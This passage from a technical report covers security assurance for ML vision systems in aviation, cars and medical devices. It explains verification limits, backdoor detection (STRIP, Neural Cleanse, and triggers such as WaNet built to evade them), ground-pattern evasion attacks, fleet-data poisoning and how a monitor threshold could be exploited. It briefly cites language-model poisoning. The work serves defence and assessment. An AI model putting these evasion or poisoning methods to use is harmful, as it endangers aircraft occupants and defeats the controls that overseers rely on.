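*NN Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024) points out that attacks can produce counterexamples but can't guarantee that none exist. Formal verification is meant to provide that guarantee for a defined set of inputs. A typical property is that the box stays within 20 metres of the correct place if no pixel of a given test image changes by more than ε. There are too many such images to run through the network, so a verifier calculates bounds on the output, layer by layer.

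A network with one input shows how this works. Let v, the change in one pixel, be anywhere between −1 and 1. Two units compute

a = max(0, v) and b = max(0, −v),

and the box moves by a + b metres. The applicant wants to prove that it never moves by more than 1.5 metres.

The simplest method is to track a range for each unit. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so this method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. That bound is too loose because a and b can't both be 1, and separate ranges don't capture that.

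A better method bounds each unit by a straight line in v:

a ≤ (v + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − v)/2.

Adding the two gives a + b ≤ 1, which proves the claim. Alternatively, the verifier can use branch and bound, which here splits the problem into v ≥ 0, where b is zero, and v ≤ 0, where a is zero. The box moves by at most 1 metre in either case. Branch and bound can make loose bounds exact, but 30 undecided units can produce about a billion cases.

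A verifier can prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time. EASA suggests using counterexamples as adversarial test cases. A timeout does not show whether the network is safe, and an applicant who reports only the completed proofs can make the result look much better than it is.

### The size of network that tools can handle

Developers of these tools compare them in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 teams took part with 13 tools. Eight teams took part the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors.

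The benchmark networks vary widely in size. The networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, are at the small end. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* describes a set of 45 that together need about 3 megabytes, or roughly 17,000 four-byte numbers per network. VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, is at the large end. Another benchmark covers vision transformers, a newer design of image network.

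*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reported that formal verifiers were slow, worked only on small networks of a simple type and did not scale to real aerospace models. The restriction on network type no longer holds, since the verifier α,β-CROWN accepts most common designs. Scale is harder to judge. Including a large network in a benchmark doesn't show that verifiers can prove much about it, because each problem concerns one narrow property, such as whether small changes to a single image leave its class the same.

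Computing time may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. The competition allows a tool six hours per benchmark, enough for 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, 20,000 test images would take an applicant at most 50 days on one machine. The result would cover only a small region around each image, not the inputs between those regions.

The competition also shows why an applicant shouldn't rely on a single tool. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. If a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the error goes unnoticed unless a competitor finds a valid counterexample. The applicant can reduce this risk by running a second, independently written verifier and a strong attack on the same problems.

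Rounding causes a further difficulty because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the tools that implement them round their results. Ladner and colleagues changed the rules on counterexamples in 2026 because tools and the reference software can calculate slightly different outputs for the same input. An aircraft computer also rounds its results and may store the weights in a shorter form. EASA expects applicants to need formal methods to show that conversion has preserved a model's properties. If the proof limits the box's movement to 18 metres and conversion adds at most 1 metre, the 20-metre claim still holds. But the applicant has to establish the 1-metre limit for the whole region, and comparing the two networks on test images isn't enough.

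A proof about the network also does not cover the software that merges its candidate boxes, so the applicant has to include that software in the property being proved or verify it separately.

### EASA's research on robustness tools

EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to find methods that applicants could use. A consortium of Airbus Protect, Numalis and the French testing laboratory LNE carried out the project. Numalis sells Saimple, one of the three verification tools the project selected. The results are the consortium's opinion and do not bind EASA.

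EASA's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), includes an experiment with a small network that looks for craters in 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images to help a spacecraft choose a landing site. The team tried to prove that the network's output would stay the same under four kinds of change. For the first two, it compared two geometric shapes for enclosing the possible outputs, zonotopes and the more precise polytopes.

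| Change allowed to the picture | Share of pictures with a proof |
|---|---|
| Every pixel, by up to 1 brightness step | 86% with zonotopes, 92% with polytopes |
| Every pixel, by up to 2 steps | 5% with zonotopes, 12% with polytopes |
| Pixels along a thin radiation streak, by up to 255 steps | 50% |
| Pixels in a lens halo, by up to 10 steps | 33% |

With one extra brightness step, most of the proofs failed. The team couldn't tell whether the network fails on the pictures left without a proof or the bounds were too loose. Loose bounds explain at least some of the missing proofs, because polytopes proved at least 85 pictures stable that zonotopes could not.

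The streak result is more relevant to a camera under attack. The test lets a few pixels take any brightness, which resembles a laser line or a narrow strip of paint more closely than a faint change across the whole picture does. Half of the pictures still passed. The result may not carry over to the runway detector, because the detector is much larger and a one-hectare pattern covers more of the image than a streak. But the applicant can copy the method of defining the region by what the attacker can reach.

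The experiment also raised a concern about poisoning, because removing one picture of each class from the training set of only about 1,000 sometimes caused a large drop in accuracy. A set of 200,000 images should be less sensitive to single removals, but the applicant can run the same test with little effort on groups of images from one annotator or one flight.

EASA's *MLEAP* executive summary recommends combining methods. It rates statistical tests as suitable for exploring unusual cases, although they can only sample the possible inputs. It rates formal methods as suitable for checking stability, mostly around individual inputs. It considers field trials and benchmarks less reliable and suggests them for low-criticality applications. That advice is reasonable for accidental disturbances, but a field trial may be the only way to see how an attacker's printed pattern looks through the real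 camera.

These findings may understate what is possible now, because the project did not select the tool that won the 2026 competition, and nnenum, one of the project's other tools, came eleventh of the 13. The problem of scale predates the project, though. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study with Collins Aerospace, applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings and concluded that the tools needed further development to scale.

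### Proofs based on random noise

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee without analysing the network's layers. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and lets the network's answers vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), proved that the winning answer stays the same if the attacker's total change to the image is less than

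R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is

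R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can change by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values, and changing them all from 0 to 1 gives a total change of √7,500 = 86.6. This is about 75 times the radius, so the proof doesn't cover the patch. It doesn't even cover turning a single black pixel white, which is a change of √3, or 1.73. To cover the patch at the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 37 times the full brightness range, which is so much noise that the runway would not be visible.

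The guarantee also takes a lot of computing. The system has to estimate pA because its true value is unknown. To be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99, it needs at least 688 noisy copies of each image that all give the same answer. At ten images a second, that means almost 7,000 network runs a second. The formula also covers only a choice between classes, whereas the detector returns coordinates. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to boxes by using the median of the noisy results.

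Smoothing could therefore support a claim about faint changes to the image data. It is no evidence against a painted field.

### Searching for backdoors

EASA's example of a test for poisoning is STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *STRIP: A Defence Against Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. It looks for inputs whose classification is suspiciously hard to change:

1. Blend the incoming image with each of a set of clean images.
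2. Run the network on every blend.
3. Calculate the entropy of each answer, a measure of how undecided the network is, and take the average.
4. Raise an alarm if the average falls below a threshold set on clean images.

Blending an image with other images normally makes a network's answer uncertain. If the image contains a trigger that survives blending, the network still gives the attacker's answer with high confidence, so its output has low entropy. For two classes, a 50:50 answer has an entropy of 1 bit and a 99:1 answer has only 0.08 bits. Gao and colleagues rejected images whose entropy fell below a threshold. When they set the threshold to reject 1% of clean images, fewer than 1% of the images with triggers got through.

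Those error rates apply to the triggers the team tested. They acknowledged that STRIP fails against a trigger that works only on images of certain classes, because blending disturbs the class as well as the trigger. In *WaNet* (2021), Nguyen and Tran used a slight warp of the whole image as the trigger. Blending destroys the warp, so the network's predictions vary as they would for a clean image.

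STRIP is also awkward to use before the model enters service, as EASA suggests, because it examines inputs and the developer doesn't know what the trigger looks like. On a clean test set, every alarm would be false. A better use is to run it on the training images, since any poisoned ones should contain the trigger. If 200 of 200,000 training images are poisoned and the published error rates hold, STRIP would flag about 2,000 clean images and nearly all the poisoned ones. A reviewer would find about one poisoned image in every 11 flagged, compared with one in 1,000 in a random sample.

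For the runway detector, the developer would have to replace entropy with a measure of how much the box moves between blends. Even then, a large, clear runway may remain recognisable in most blends and be mistaken for a trigger. The applicant therefore can't use the published error rates as evidence without new measurements.

Another approach doesn't need any images with the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for the smallest pattern that pushes every image into a given class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor. The developer of the runway detector could search for a small ground pattern that moves the box the same way in most images. Such a pattern is dangerous whether someone planted the weakness or the network learned it by accident. The search works less well for triggers that are large or change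 the whole image.

To measure how well either method works, someone outside the testing team can plant backdoors in copies of the network and mix them with clean copies. If the testers find all 20 planted backdoors, their miss rate for backdoors of that kind could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The clean copies are needed because a method that reports a backdoor in every network would also find all 20. The planted backdoors should include some with triggers that the method's inventors didn't try.

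### Refutation testing

Ordinary verification checks whether a control meets its requirements. In refutation testing, independent testers try to produce the effect that the control should prevent. ED-203A/DO-356A, the aviation standard for security methods, treats refutation as a separate set of assurance activities. Refutation can replace exhaustive testing, which is impossible for most systems. For conventional software, testers might send huge numbers of malformed inputs or try to break in.

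For the runway detector, the claim about the 20-metre shift is specific enough for testers to try to refute. They could optimise patterns on the network, try them in a simulator and then print the best ones. They should also try simple attacks, such as painting full-size white markings, because a team that specialises in neural networks may overlook them.

Refutation also works on controls that involve people. With management's permission, a tester at the first labelling company could try to get 200 false boxes into a copy of the training set. The reviewers would not know which week the test is. If 150 get through, the second company's checks are too weak to justify a high difficulty rating. The developer then destroys the copy to keep the false labels out of the real training run.

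When testers fail to break a control, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried. The applicant and the authority should agree in advance on the testers' skills, access and time, for example three specialists for six weeks with access to all the model's weights. Otherwise the applicant may be tempted to stop as soon as the first attacks fail. The testers should record everything they try so that a later team can start from the most promising attempts.

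If the testers refute the claim, training the network to ignore that one pattern won't restore it. The applicant can tighten the map check, add another sensor or restrict the display to better visibility, and then the testers have to search again.

### Whether safety evidence covers security

Robustness tests that an applicant has already run for safety may also partly satisfy IS-03, because a network responds to a changed pixel in the same way whether dust or an attacker changed it. If the applicant has proved that no change within ε moves the box too far, the proof holds for both causes.

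Most safety evidence is not of that kind, however. Under LM-02, EASA wants the disturbances in stability tests to be representative of the design domain, which leads testers to choose realistic noise. Durand and colleagues propose estimating the probability that a landing system fails across its operating conditions, weighting rare cases by how often they occur. A hostile pattern would get almost no weight, so the estimate can't support IS-03. But the failures found while producing it are good places for an attacker, and therefore a tester, to start searching.

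The safety monitor in the sign reader shows how a sensible safety decision can leave a system open to attack. Dmitriev and colleagues compare the boxes from their two networks by dividing the area of overlap by the total area the boxes cover. Their monitor suppresses the output if the result is below 0.32, a threshold they chose to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

For two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, the ratio is (1 − s)/(1 + s), which falls to 0.32 when s is about 0.52. Under the same rule in the runway detector, an attacker could move the first network's box by about 23 metres on a runway 45 metres wide, even if the second network were exactly right. The example claim allows only 20 metres. The monitor in this design passes on the first network's box, so the pilots would see the shifted box.

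Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. EASA uses "stability" for regular inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, while the international standards use "robustness" for both. Cofer (2023), in slides for Collins Aerospace, instead links adversarial inputs to stability and uses "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the design domain. A statement that "robustness testing is complete" could therefore be true even if nobody has tested the system against attacks.

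Safety evidence can count towards IS-03 when it holds for every input in a defined set and the attacker can't supply inputs outside that set. Average error rates, tests with random noise and failure probabilities don't meet this condition.

### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor can start with the threat list and ask which evidence supports each claimed reduction in risk. A proof that a model withstands small pixel changes may not address any threat on the list.

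| Evidence | What to ask for | Reason to send it back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tests | The attacker's knowledge and limits; the worst result for each approach | The search ignored the controls, or the applicant reports only averages |
| Flight trials | The number of flights, the light and weather, and results for a non-optimised pattern | Too few flights for the claimed success rate |
| Formal proof | The exact region, and the share of all test images with a completed proof | The proof applies only to the network before conversion |
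| Randomised smoothing | The radius, translated into a change an attacker could make | The applicant uses it as evidence against patches |
| Backdoor search | Detection and false-alarm rates on copies of this network with planted backdoors | The error rates come from another network |
| Refutation testing | The testers' independence, access and time, and a record of failed attempts | The testers knew less than the attacker in the threat list |

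For the painted markings, a reasonable set of evidence would combine attack tests on the complete system, flight trials of the strongest patterns, a refutation exercise, and proofs for the map check's conventional software. This evidence would not prove that every possible pattern fails, so the assessor would have to decide whether the search was thorough enough for a minor threat condition. If the applicant later connected the detector to the autopilot, the assessor would be right to demand more evidence.

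## Keeping an approved system secure in service

The evidence used to approve the runway detector covers one version of the model and the attacks testers knew about. The aircraft may then fly for decades, while researchers publish new attacks and old detector units reach the second-hand market. In Europe, the companies involved have continuing duties under Part-IS, the information security rules for aviation organisations, while the continuing airworthiness rules cover the aircraft itself.

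### Duties under Part-IS

Part-IS consists of two regulations. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1645* has applied to design organisations, manufacturers and airports since 16 October 2025, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* to airlines, maintenance companies and others since 22 February 2026.

Each organisation must run an information security management system, a documented set of policies, roles and procedures for finding and reducing security risks to aviation safety. An organisation can get an exemption if it shows the authority that its activities pose no such risk to itself or others, which would be hard for a company that trains models for aircraft.

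In its risk assessment, the organisation lists its exposed activities, systems and data, as well as its links with other organisations. It rates each risk by how likely the threat is and how severely it would affect safety. It also has to update the assessment when its knowledge changes, so a newly published attack is a reason to reopen it even if nothing in the organisation has changed.

In EASA's guidance for authorities, *AMC & GM to Part-IS.AR* (2025), safety specialists give security specialists a target likelihood for a successful attack and an acceptable level of uncertainty. The security specialists then report what they have achieved. For the painted field, any likelihood would be largely guesswork, so the uncertainty may be more informative.

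EASA's ORG-02 provision connects these duties to machine learning. EASA expects an organisation to assess security risks continuously through design, production and operation, and suggests considering poisoned data sets and denial of service through malformed or deliberately slow inputs. The detector's developer should also consider evasion and stolen units, which these suggestions do not cover.

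The airline still has its own duties after the detector is approved. According to EASA's *FAQ n.139296*, a certified aircraft is an important element of an operator's Part-IS scope, and the operator has to add organisational procedures to those that come from certification. For example, the airline decides who may load software into the detector and how to check their identity.

### Suppliers outside the rules

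A company that only collects or labels images will usually fall outside Part-IS, but its customer still has to manage the risk. EASA's *Supply chain*, a set of questions and answers, allows the customer either to put controls in its own organisation, such as comparing labels from two companies, or to require them of the supplier by contract. In-house controls are easier to verify, but a contract can cover things the customer never sees, such as shared passwords.

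The stricter rules on contracted work, which include access for the authority, apply only to suppliers that carry out security management tasks, such as monitoring the training server. EASA said this about the 2023 regulation, but it probably holds for design organisations too, because EASA's *Development of acceptable means of compliance and guidance material* (2023) contains almost identical draft guidance for the two regulations. If the developer wants an assessor to be able to inspect the labelling company, it should write that into the contract.

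The table shows what the duties mean in practice. The first company is outside Part-IS and has these duties only through its contract.

| Duty | Company that collects or labels images | Company that trains the model | Company that buys the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | Names a person responsible for image security | Covers data sets, training servers and tools | Adds detector units and loading equipment to its existing system |
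| Risk assessment | Tells the customer about its subcontractors and remote access | Includes suppliers and newly published attacks | Includes access to units and the data they record |
| Contracted activities | Accepts inspections and limits on access | Chooses between its own checks and contractual ones | Does the same for the developer, but stays accountable |
| Detection | Looks for unusual bulk changes to labels | Compares hashes, labels and test results with a baseline | Compares detector behaviour in service with a baseline |
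| Response | Locks accounts and preserves copies | Stops training and traces affected models | Switches off the display and keeps the affected units |
| Reporting | Reports security events to the customer | Reports to the authority and any other design approval holder affected | Reports to the authority and the design approval holder |

Many of these systems are still new. Akyurek (2026) explains in *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* that authorities expected suitable procedures to be in place by February 2026 but allow organisations another 18 months to show that the procedures work. Until about August 2027, an assessor may therefore find a complete manual but little experience of using it.

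### What to record in service

Under objective SA-02, EASA asks the applicant to identify the data needed for continuous safety assessment and to protect their integrity. The data should show whether performance is declining and whether the design assumptions still hold, for example whether the detector still operates in the conditions it was trained for. Under SA-03, the applicant defines metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods.

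In a hypothetical fleet, 200 aircraft each make four approaches a day, or 5,600 a week. The detector's checks normally remove the box on 1% of approaches, or 56 a week, mostly because of glare or dirt. The developer sets an alarm at 80 removals a week. If removals are independent, chance alone would trigger it less than once in ten years.

Snow falls at airports where the fleet makes 600 approaches a week, and the removal rate there rises from 1% to 6%. That adds 30 removals, which brings the total to 86 and triggers the alarm. If someone instead lays out a pattern at an airport where the fleet makes 40 approaches a week, and every aircraft loses its box, the total rises to about 96 and triggers the same alarm.

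Counting removals by airport narrows the search. If the fleet serves 140 airports equally, each normally has 0.4 removals a week. An alarm set at five removals in a week would go off by chance at one of the 140 airports about once every two years, and an attack that always worked would trigger it on the fifth approach. But a snowstorm that removed the box on 15% of an airport's approaches would also trigger it, by causing six removals.

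For airworthiness, EASA suggests basing the evaluation period on maintenance requirements identified during certification, which suits problems that develop slowly. An attack may take only one morning, so a weekly evaluation could come too late. The developer should update the count whenever an aircraft sends data, and the airline should act on a pilot's report without waiting for the alarm.

The map check tolerates shifts of up to 50 metres, so it does not remove a box that an attack has moved by only 30. The developer therefore also needs the distance between the box and the mapped runway on every approach. If that distance normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 metres, independently on each approach, the average over 40 approaches has a standard deviation of 10/√40 = 1.6 metres. A steady 30-metre shift at one runway would stand out. A mistake in the map or newly repainted markings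 could produce the same shift.

### Telling an attack from bad weather

SA-02 and SA-03 are about detecting a loss of safety margin, and they don't ask the applicant to distinguish an attack from drift, a gradual change in operating conditions. An investigator needs more than the alarm count to do that:

- the original camera images, with the time, aircraft position and weather
- the network's candidate boxes and the reason for each removal
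- the unit's serial number, software version and model hash
- failed checks on the camera link, and a log of who opened or loaded the unit

The investigator can start by replaying the images on a trusted copy of the model, using the same type of hardware. If the copy draws a different box, the unit may be faulty or someone may have altered it. If the boxes match, the cause is probably in the scene, the camera data or the approved model.

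Comparing aircraft helps to distinguish between possible causes of a problem. If many aircraft have trouble at the same runway, that suggests a problem with the scene or the map. Trouble on a single aircraft at many runways suggests a fault in its camera, cable or unit. If many aircraft have trouble at many runways, the season may have changed, or the model may contain a backdoor with a common trigger.

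The investigator can also cover small parts of a saved image one at a time. If hiding one patch of field restores the correct box, someone should inspect that field quickly, before the pattern disappears. This result makes snow a less likely cause, because snow usually affects the whole picture, but it doesn't prove intent.

Saving the images takes planning because storage is limited. A three-minute approach at ten images a second produces 1,800 images. At one megabyte each, four approaches a day produce 7.2 gigabytes, so a 256-gigabyte store holds about five weeks of flying. With quarterly reviews, the unit would overwrite most of the evidence before anyone examined it.

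Some alarms will remain unexplained. The European Commission requires organisations to keep records of events that may have been undetected incidents until they have reassessed those events. These records should include, for example, an alarm that someone attributed to snow without looking at the images.

### A newly published attack

Suppose a university team publishes a one-hectare ground pattern that moves the runway box by 35 metres without triggering a warning. The developer reproduces the result at 10:00 on a Monday. In the approved security case, the developer had claimed that no such pattern could move the box by more than 20 metres. The developer had also rated the threat as minor because of the map check, and that rating no longer holds.

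Part-IS applies even though nobody has attacked an aircraft, because it also covers vulnerabilities that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. The developer has to notify the authority as soon as it knows of the problem and submit a report within 72 hours, in this case by 10:00 on Thursday. A follow-up report describes the remedy. If the aircraft manufacturer holds the design approval, the developer also has to tell the manufacturer.

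More warning would have helped. Under ORG-05, EASA recommends a process for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. A researcher who could reach the right engineer might have agreed to delay publication.

The developer has four main choices. The times in the table are assumptions.

| Choice | Time to take effect | Evidence it reopens | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limit: use the display only in good visibility | 3 days | Operating concept, severity rating, crew procedures | Pilots lose the display when it helps most |
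| Added monitor: reduce the map tolerance to 20 metres | 3 months | Monitor requirements and software tests, safety assessment, attack tests, pilot trials | More false removals |
| Retraining with the new patterns | 9 months | Data, training, conversion, performance and robustness tests, proofs, security tests | Another pattern may work |
| Withdrawal: switch the detector off | 1 day | Safety assessment and crew procedures without the display | The function is gone |

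Tightening the map check would remove many correct boxes. If the distance between box and map follows a bell curve with the same 10-metre standard deviation, ordinary variation exceeds 50 metres about once in 1.7 million comparisons, but exceeds 20 metres once in 22. With a 20-metre limit, even a single comparison per approach would make pilots lose the box on nearly 5% of approaches. The developer would probably have to improve the position data first, which would mean revisiting still more evidence.

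The fleet makes 800 approaches a day. If airlines kept using the detector unchanged for the nine months that retraining takes, the fleet would make about 216,000 approaches with a publicly known weakness. The operating limit would reduce that to about 2,400, all made before the limit took effect. It makes sense to impose the limit immediately and then decide whether the display is valuable enough to justify a new monitor or a retrained model. If the pattern could also fool pilots in good visibility, withdrawal would be safer.

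### Fast fixes and slow approval

The European Commission requires organisations to treat unacceptable risks "in a timely manner" and to reach a safe state after an incident within a recovery time they set in advance. Re-approving a retrained model may take far longer. The conflict is manageable for the runway detector because pilots can switch it off and still land.

Aviation authorities classify design changes as minor or major. An approved design organisation can generally approve a minor change itself, while a major one normally goes to the authority. EASA acknowledges that AI may require new criteria for classifying changes. A small change in the training data can have a large effect on what a model does, so the number of altered weights would be a poor criterion.

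Some security fixes don't change the model. After patching the unit's communication software, for example, the developer can replay the whole test set and check that every box is identical to the one produced before the patch. Any difference needs an explanation. A perfect match supports a limited re-approval, but the developer still has to test the timing and the patched software itself.

Part 21, the EU's rules for aircraft design and production, has an established procedure for faults that make an aircraft unsafe. The design approval holder collects and analyses reports, informs the authority of potentially unsafe conditions and investigates them. If the authority confirms an unsafe condition, it decides what must be done and by when, and issues an airworthiness directive that operators must follow. The directive could require airlines to switch the detector off long before a new model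 is ready. It also identifies the affected aircraft and the deadline, which could help an attacker choose a target.

Aviation has a security standard for systems in service, known as DO-355A in the United States and ED-204A in Europe. According to GlobalSpec, it covers operation, support, maintenance, administration and decommissioning, and an organisation that subcontracts this work remains responsible for it. EUROCAE published the first edition as *Information Security Guidance for Continuing Airworthiness* (2014) and the current one in September 2020, before EASA's first guidance on machine learning. An applicant can use the standard to organise software loading, access and maintenance, but probably has to write its own procedures for drift alarms and retraining. GlobalSpec also describes the standard as a companion to ED-202A, which EUROCAE has since replaced.

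The developer can do some of the re-approval work in advance. During the original project, it could test the map check at tolerances of 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres and agree with the authority on when the developer may change the setting. It could also draft the wording of an operating limit and practise a full retraining run. The adjustable tolerance then needs protection, because an attacker who raised it to 500 metres would disable the check.

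### Images sent back from the fleet

EASA's proposed rules would prevent safety-related systems from learning in service, as Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* confirms. The developer can still collect images from the fleet and use them to train the next version offline. This improves coverage of unusual conditions, but it also lets an outsider get images into the training set without breaking into a server.

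If the developer saves one image from each approach, a pattern at the airport with 40 approaches a week appears in 280 images after seven weeks. For comparison, 250 poisoned documents were enough in the language-model experiments, although that number doesn't transfer directly to images.

Developers often prefer images that the current model found difficult, which increases the share of new images an attacker can control. In the monitoring example, a developer that kept one image from every flagged approach would collect about 96 a week, 40 of them from the attacked airport. The attacker would control 42% of the new images while affecting less than 1% of the fleet's approaches.

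The pattern does the most damage if the developer uses the detector's own boxes as labels, because the next model is then trained to reproduce the false box. Annotators should draw their own box before they see the detector's. The developer can also limit the number of images from each airport and keep flagged images out of training until someone has explained the alarm. The usual provenance checks still apply, but they won't reveal a staged scene.

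### Retiring units that still hold a model

A retired detector unit contains the weights, and possibly recorded images and the keys that authenticate its data. The owner should erase all of these and verify the erasure, or physically destroy the storage if verification is impossible. The developer should also stop accepting data signed with the unit's keys. Otherwise, whoever buys the unit might be able to send the developer false images that appear to come from the fleet.

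Units leave service through dismantling, but also when airlines send them for repair, sell spares or lose track of equipment after accidents. An attacker needs only one unit, and with 200 installed and 30 spares, a disposal process that worked 99% of the time would still leave about two unaccounted for.

An attacker can still make use of a model after an update replaces it. If the developer trains the new version on mostly the same images, a pattern designed to fool the old version may also fool the new one. Airlines should therefore erase replaced models as carefully as they erase current ones.

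The developer needs to keep a protected copy of every approved model, together with its training data and records, because an investigator may need them to find out whether a backdoor was present from the start. Part-IS requires organisations to keep risk and incident records for at least five years, but that minimum is too short for a detector that may fly for twenty. The developer should keep this evidence for as long as any aircraft carries the model, and for some years after the last unit is retired.

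## Applying the same steps to cars, medical devices and industrial plant

Car manufacturers, medical device companies and plant owners face much the same attacks as the developer of the runway detector. A sticker can mislead a camera that reads road signs, altered labels can plant a backdoor in a tumour detector, and false sensor readings can hide a failing pump. The sectors differ in who judges the evidence and in how quickly a company can replace a weak model.

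### Cars: approving the company and the vehicle

The main cybersecurity rule for cars is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Many countries outside Europe also apply UNECE's vehicle regulations. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne, the rule has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The United States doesn't use this system, and manufacturers there certify their own cars.

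A national approval authority first audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, which must cover development, production and the years when the cars are on the road. The resulting certificate lasts for up to three years. The authority then assesses each vehicle type. The manufacturer must provide an exhaustive risk assessment, a description of its security measures and test results. The authority or its appointed laboratory also tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated high.

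UNECE lists threats that manufacturers must consider. None is specific to machine learning, but several are closely related. Poisoning could fall under compromised supplies or under software altered before an otherwise sound update. Model theft could fall under extraction of proprietary software. Another entry covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor.

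The magnet example is a physical attack, which the FAA's definition of an attack excludes. But the listed measure against it is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which would not stop someone from putting a sticker on a road sign, because that requires no access to the car. The measure against altered software is a secure update procedure, which would deliver a model with a backdoor as reliably as a clean one.

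UNECE also requires manufacturers to consider any other relevant risk and to find another measure where the listed one is insufficient. A careful manufacturer will therefore include evasion, but one that only works through the list could miss it. One of the proposed changes, from May 2026, would exempt some ordinary equipment that connects to a vehicle only for power, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It does not concern learned models.

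### Combining feasibility with impact

VicOne describes ISO/SAE 21434 as the engineering standard that manufacturers widely use to meet the UN regulation. Engineers rate how badly an attack could affect safety, finances, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe. They then identify possible attack paths and rate the feasibility of each from very low to high. One way to rate feasibility is by the time, expertise, product knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attacker needs.

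The manufacturer can choose how to combine the two ratings. A simple formula is

risk = 1 + impact × feasibility.

Suppose impact is scored 0, 1, 1.5 or 2 from negligible to severe, feasibility is scored with the same numbers from very low to high, and risk is 1 plus the product of the two scores. The risk then runs from 1 to 5. If a misread speed-limit sign has a severe impact and the sticker attack has medium feasibility, the risk is 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4. If the manufacturer rates the feasibility as very low, the risk drops to 1, the same as for an attack with negligible impact. If someone then publishes a tool that makes the attack easy, the risk rises to 5, although the car hasn't changed.

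The result therefore depends heavily on the feasibility rating, which is hard to determine for attacks on learned models. A manufacturer could cite the low average success rate that Wang and colleagues found for sign stickers to support a low rating, although an attacker needs only one combination that works. The authority is also less likely to test an attack that has a low rating.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, covers harm from errors and inadequate outputs of AI components. Following it produces records of data and training that can support a security case, as EASA's learning assurance does, but it doesn't replace an analysis of attackers.

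### Medical devices: rating what an attacker can exploit

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell many kinds of medical device. For a large share of these devices, the company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Since March 2023, the law has also required applicants to provide cybersecurity information for any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Applicants must have a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale, processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and an inventory of software components. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives non-binding recommendations on how to comply. The agency considers even a device with a USB port able to connect to the internet, so a unit like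 the runway detector would probably count as a cyber device if mechanics loaded its software through a connector.

The FDA expects device makers to rate exploitability rather than the likelihood of an attack, because likelihood can't be estimated from historical data or modelling. Before sale, a company can either assume the worst case or justify a milder rating for the device's whole life. The agency reasons that if a tester can exploit a weakness now, attackers will probably find it easier later.

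Connected devices also need a "multi-patient harm view", which describes how the system resists attacks that could hurt many people at once. The FDA gives the example of all the bedside monitors on a hospital network restarting together when there are too few staff to watch every patient.

The agency's recommended tests include malformed inputs and attempts to break into the device, but the list doesn't name evasion or poisoning. FDA's separate January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers both. *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, mentions data poisoning, model inversion and model theft. The security consultancy Blue Goat Cyber counts seven examples in the draft: poisoning, inversion or stealing, evasion, leakage, overfitting, bias and drift. The last three usually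 happen by accident, but an attacker could also cause them.

The draft is marked "Not for Implementation", but the FDA is already asking companies about the subject. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in questions specific to machine learning, including some about poisoning and some about products that don't connect to the internet. The agency has also recognised a 2025 report on machine-learning devices from AAMI, an American association for medical technology. Hogan Lovells is a law firm that advises companies on FDA submissions, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulty, but its account is a good reason to prepare the evidence early.

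EASA also applies AI objectives before its rules are final, but writes them into each project. A medical device company may learn what the reviewer wants only after applying. It can reduce that risk by using the FDA's procedure for discussing a design before submission.

### Approving model changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a company get approval for specified future changes to a model. The plan describes the changes, the procedure for making and testing them, and their expected effects. If a later change stays within the plan, the company can release it without a new application.

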